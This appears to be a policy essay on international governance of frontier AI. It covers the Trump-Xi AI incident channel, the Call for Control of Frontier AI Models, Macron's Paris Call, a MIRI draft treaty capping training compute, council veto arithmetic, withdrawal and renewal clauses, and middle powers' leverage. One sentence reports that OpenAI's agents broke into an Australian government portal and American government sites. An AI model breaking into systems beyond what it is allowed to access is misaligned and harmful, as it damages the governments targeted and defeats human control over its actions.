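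CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". But in November the Chinese state newspaper Global Times still used "artificial intelligence" in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). One side's account of an agreement is evidently not a reliable guide to the terms both sides accepted.

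Bessent said on 11 November that the dialogue had begun, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later, official statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, as EconoTimes noted in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, the Brazilian outlet Veja expected the two governments to settle the details in the days after their leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November.

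The day after that meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview, he said that "no major military operation" should begin without a human, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The second version is much narrower, because most military decisions are not about starting a major operation. VOA noted that neither version appears in any written statement released after the talks.

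According to the Chinese account, Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Trump told Fox News both leaders wanted regulations. On the same trip, however, he attacked "globalist regulation". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) makes the strongest claim, that the two agreed to establish minimum guardrails for managing AI safety. But BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, and Bessent's remarks to CNBC, as Reuters and Bloomberg reported them, include no claim that broad.

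Either government can stop the channel from working by not using it, and neither has accepted a published obligation to use it. The United States has proposed more so far. It made the alert proposal and kept its chip controls out of it, and three days before the Shenzhen meeting it restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. China protested but kept talking. It may have accepted this for the sake of other business, since the same summit covered tariff reductions and the trade truce. But no report links those concessions to AI, so calling them side payments would be a guess.

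A channel between Washington and Beijing leaves out other countries, even when an incident affects them. Veja mentions that OpenAI's agents had broken into an Australian government portal as well as American government sites. Neither Washington nor Beijing has a duty under the channel to tell Australia anything.

### The Call for Control

Australia's prime minister was one of the leaders who endorsed a broader proposal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), in September. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched it on 21 September, two days before AI executives addressed the UN Security Council. The full text is on the Finnish president's website.

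The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models asks companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN member states to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models reach certain capabilities. The call does not specify who would make the testing mandatory.

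Reports differ on how many countries signed. The Finnish page lists 22 names from 20 states and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) also counted 22 leaders. But a day after the launch, Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) counted 21 countries and the Commission. Stanciuc may have counted Finland twice, or another government may have joined, since the call remained open for endorsement.

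The first supporters included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India. The Netherlands also signed, but the call does not cover chips or chipmaking machines and sets no penalty for companies that refuse testing.

No government could have stopped the others from issuing the call, because it binds nobody. The UN General Assembly could create the proposed institution to set standards, and neither the United States nor China has a veto there. But the institution could not verify what happens in American or Chinese data centres without permission from those governments. Supporters of the nuclear test ban face a similar limit, because they have a working monitoring system but no right to demand an inspection.

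Finland and Norway may still have influenced later texts by writing first. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, welcomed the call and repeated its proposal for an institution almost word for word, in remarks quoted by the Hindustan Times. But the United Nations, unlike a committee with a fixed agenda, has no rule that makes their text the basis for negotiation. Britain could produce a competing text. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during its coming G20 presidency, Stanciuc reported.

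France has also pursued its own initiative, Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety. In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it and promised mechanisms for shutting down their systems. The French group CeSIA objected that the call was too weak, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

| Text or commitment | Who wrote or proposed it | Who can block it | What is binding |
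|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Council members, the EU and 11 other states | No single state | The whole text, for states that ratify, once it is in force |
| US-China incident channel | The United States proposed it | Either government | No published duty |
| Shenzhen understanding on military AI | No published text | Either government | Nothing in writing |
| Call for Control | Finland and Norway launched it | Nobody can stop the call; Washington and Beijing can refuse verification | Nothing |
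| Paris Call | France launched it | Each company can decline for itself | Nothing; companies make voluntary promises |

### An agreement run by two states

An agreement that limited AI development would need far more detail than any of these. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) have drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that thinks superintelligence (AI much more capable than people at every mental task) is likely to cause human extinction if built with current methods. They accept that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

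The draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that many operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. The agreement would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or make the limits harder to verify.

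An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. In a council of two, each member has a veto unless the rules let one act alone. On Coleman's measures, two members with vetoes each have a power to prevent action of 1 and a power to initiate it of 1/3. The council could add other states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development". But Scher and colleagues also want changes to require few parties, so that the agreement can adapt quickly. Each added veto would make it harder to tighten a limit that new algorithms have made too loose.

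A seat on the council might give a third state very little influence. Suppose the council had three members, decided by majority and kept the American and Chinese vetoes. The two founders would form a majority on their own, so the third member could never affect a decision, like Luxembourg in 1958.

With five members under the same rule, a decision would need both founders and at least one of the other three members. Seven of the 32 possible sets of supporters could pass it. Each founder could block all seven by withdrawing its support, while each other member could block only the one in which it was the founders' sole partner. A non-founder's power to prevent would therefore be 1/7 and its power to initiate 1/25, compared with 1 and 7/25 for a founder. A state that wants real influence therefore has to negotiate the voting rule before it joins.

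Washington and Beijing may have little reason to offer a holdout state a better rule, because together they would have what Gruber calls go-it-alone power. Scher and colleagues expect a US-China coalition to attract nearly all other states by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and to impose economic sanctions where that fails. If necessary, they expect the coalition to disrupt a holdout's attempt to develop superintelligence.

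However, the same analysis shows that the founders need the rest of the world. Scher and colleagues think that without global enforcement, an agreement between the United States and China would probably hold for only a couple of years before the next developer caught up. Even so, most countries have little to bargain with, because the coalition could keep chips away from them. States that make chips or chipmaking machines are in a stronger position. The founders would need their help to track every new chip for as long as the agreement lasted, and this kind of lasting need earned states institutional roles in the ozone and seabed regimes. Taiwan would be the difficult case, because China claims it as its territory and would be very unlikely to accept it as a fellow council member.

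Within the United States, the president and the Senate could each block a treaty. It would need 67 votes in a full Senate, so from January 2027 at least 11 Republicans would have to agree. Trump could avoid that vote by making an executive agreement, but his successor could drop it just as easily.

### Who decides when the limits end

Whoever can end an agreement or refuse to renew it has leverage long after signing. Scher and colleagues want their proposed limits to last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how the parties would know when developers could do so. Finke assumes a similar cap on training computation, with China and the NATO countries as parties, and looks for conditions under which they would raise it.

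Older treaties provide little guidance on when an agreement should end. Finke examined eight cases, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found that none defined when its purpose would be fulfilled and the treaty would end. They mostly regulate how a single dissatisfied state can leave.

Scher and colleagues' condition, as Finke quotes it, is an "established consensus about the efficacy of ASI-alignment methods", meaning methods for making a superintelligence pursue the goals people intend. A council of experts could judge whether this condition has been met. Finke worries that governments may disagree with the experts about which risks matter or how cautious to be, and may not join if the experts can overrule them.

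Finke instead recommends a fixed period without any relaxation of the cap, during which a new organisation, set up at the start, would specify the conditions for raising it later. This leaves the hardest part of the design to the organisation, so a state that joined without a say in the organisation's membership or voting rule would be accepting terms that nobody had yet written.

Any party could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke bases this period on how quickly a rival could catch up. A state outside the agreement that acquired enough chips might build a large data centre in about four months, the fastest time so far, and the parties would need to be free of the limits by then. The notice period is short by historical standards, since 72 per cent of those in a sample of 86 agreements were longer.

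The earlier line from lax to strict shows why these clauses matter for a pivotal actor. Suppose a regime at 80 is in force, and a party whose ideal is 30 regrets joining. If the regime has no end date and changes need everyone's consent, the status quo is 80, and any partner that prefers 80 can block a change. If the regime lapses after ten years unless every party renews it, the status quo is then 0. The reluctant party will accept nothing above 60, so the others must soften the regime or lose it.

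A right to withdraw has the same effect for a party whose departure would end the agreement. The United States or China could use the four-month clause to threaten to leave at any time and reopen the terms. A small state such as Latvia could not, because the others would carry on without it and it would lose whatever benefits membership brought.

A collective decision on renewal can help smaller states more, as it did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995. After the treaty's initial 25-year term, a conference of the parties had to decide how long to extend it. The nuclear powers wanted a permanent extension and got it, but the conference also adopted disarmament principles, a stronger review process and a resolution that Arab states had demanded on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. These were political commitments that left the treaty itself unchanged, and once the extension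 was permanent, the non-nuclear states could not use renewal as leverage again.

A fixed term also has drawbacks. Finke points out that developers could spend its final years preparing to expand, and that everyone with an interest in the outcome would know exactly when to lobby.

### Can middle powers do more than accept or refuse?

Middle powers are unlikely to get a veto over a US-China agreement, so the dispute about their influence is mainly about what they can do with their markets, expertise and laws. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews this dispute before adding its own evidence. It defines middle powers more narrowly, counting only jurisdictions that host no developer of frontier models.

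Pooling their markets can give middle powers influence over AI developers as a group without giving it to each of them. Suppose three countries bring a developer annual profits of $4 billion, $3 billion and $2 billion, and complying with a strict safety rule would cost it $6.5 billion a year however many of them adopted the rule. If only one country adopted it, the developer would leave that country rather than comply. If all three did, it would comply and keep $2.5 billion a year. But the two larger markets, worth $7 billion together, are enough to make it comply, and no group without both of them is. The smallest country is therefore never decisive, and the other two can write the rule without it.

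How much a market can achieve also depends on what compliance requires. In the review, Christoph argues that developers can satisfy AI rules country by country, because under many of these rules the model stays the same everywhere and only the paperwork differs. The EU's privacy law, by contrast, made them rebuild their data systems, after which they had little reason to maintain a weaker version elsewhere. Iradukunda replies that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, so making a separate version for each market would be expensive and the code becomes a global minimum for companies that sign it.

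Experience with that code partly supports the hopeful side. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, although the American government disliked European regulation of American companies. Meta refused to sign. The signatories had a reason to cooperate because the AI Act's duties would bind them with or without the code.

Testing capacity is a second possible source of influence. A government whose experts find a dangerous flaw can affect how developers and other governments define an unacceptable risk, without threatening anyone. Britain's AI Security Institute is the best-known example, but its influence is fragile because it can depend on another government's permission to test models. Until 11 October 2026, the Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving the institute early access to their models, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee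 advanced AI*.

The policy analyst Anton Leicht makes the sceptical case most fully. In Schwab and colleagues' summary, he argues that international rules cannot bind an American government that regards control over its AI industry as a strategic necessity. He also thinks the EU's repeated delays and the political difficulty of enforcing its AI Act against leading developers undermine the Act as a model for others. Middle powers without a developer of their own suffer AI's disruption and get few of the gains, so their position is getting worse. He advises them to concentrate on how people use AI models in their countries. According to a report from the think tank Chatham House, global coordination in general will probably become feasible only after a cross-border crisis.

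Dependence on foreign models strengthens this case. A country whose hospitals and businesses rely on an American model would hurt itself by excluding it, so its threat to exclude the model is weak, like that of a state facing exclusion from a treaty. The country could make conditional access more credible by first arranging an alternative, such as an openly released model. But many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so this may only replace one dependence with another.

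Schwab and colleagues then examine what twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, had adopted or proposed by 30 July 2026. They look for provisions on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents.

| Finding | Figure |
|---|---|
| Jurisdictions with provisions on at least three of the four subjects | 16 of 20 |
| Jurisdictions with provisions on all four | 11 |
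| Jurisdictions with more than one provision on each of the four | 5 |
| Share of provisions in binding law | 22% |
| Share of binding instruments that do not define general-purpose AI | 75% |
| Jurisdictions outside the EU with a binding duty on developers to have models evaluated | 0 |

Most of the binding duties fall on companies that use AI, buy it or run platforms. Prohibitions concern how a system is used nearly four times as often as what it can do. Many of the jurisdictions have bodies that evaluate models, but almost none of these bodies can act on their findings.

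The mapping is a working paper, and it counts a sentence in a national strategy the same as an article of a statute. The pattern is still clear enough to answer part of the question. Nineteen of the twenty jurisdictions can at most keep a model out or restrict its use, and they have no binding evaluation duty that they could use to change how a developer builds or tests it. Their position is close to what the sceptics describe, a choice between accepting and refusing.

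It is harder to tell from their laws whether they could do more. A government may not have imposed duties on developers because it has no leverage, wants the investment, or hasn't got round to it yet. Schwab and colleagues note that Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the sample, although neither is among the largest markets. If those drafts become law, the developers' response will be a better test of leverage than anything the twenty have enacted so far.

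Schwab and colleagues think middle powers can build the machinery that binding treaties would need, such as evaluation bodies and incident reporting, but they don't think these states acting alone can write binding treaties that constrain the leading laboratories. They also argue that governments can close many of the gaps in their own laws before the world agrees on which capabilities to prohibit.

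Shared incident reporting and testing could give middle powers influence over design if Washington and Beijing came to rely on them. For example, an agreement might adopt an existing incident form or test because replacing it would take too long. But a great power can also use other countries' tests and ignore their views on the rules. The 20 states that first signed the Call for Control could start building a shared reporting system now without anyone else's consent, and the call already commits them to supporting one.
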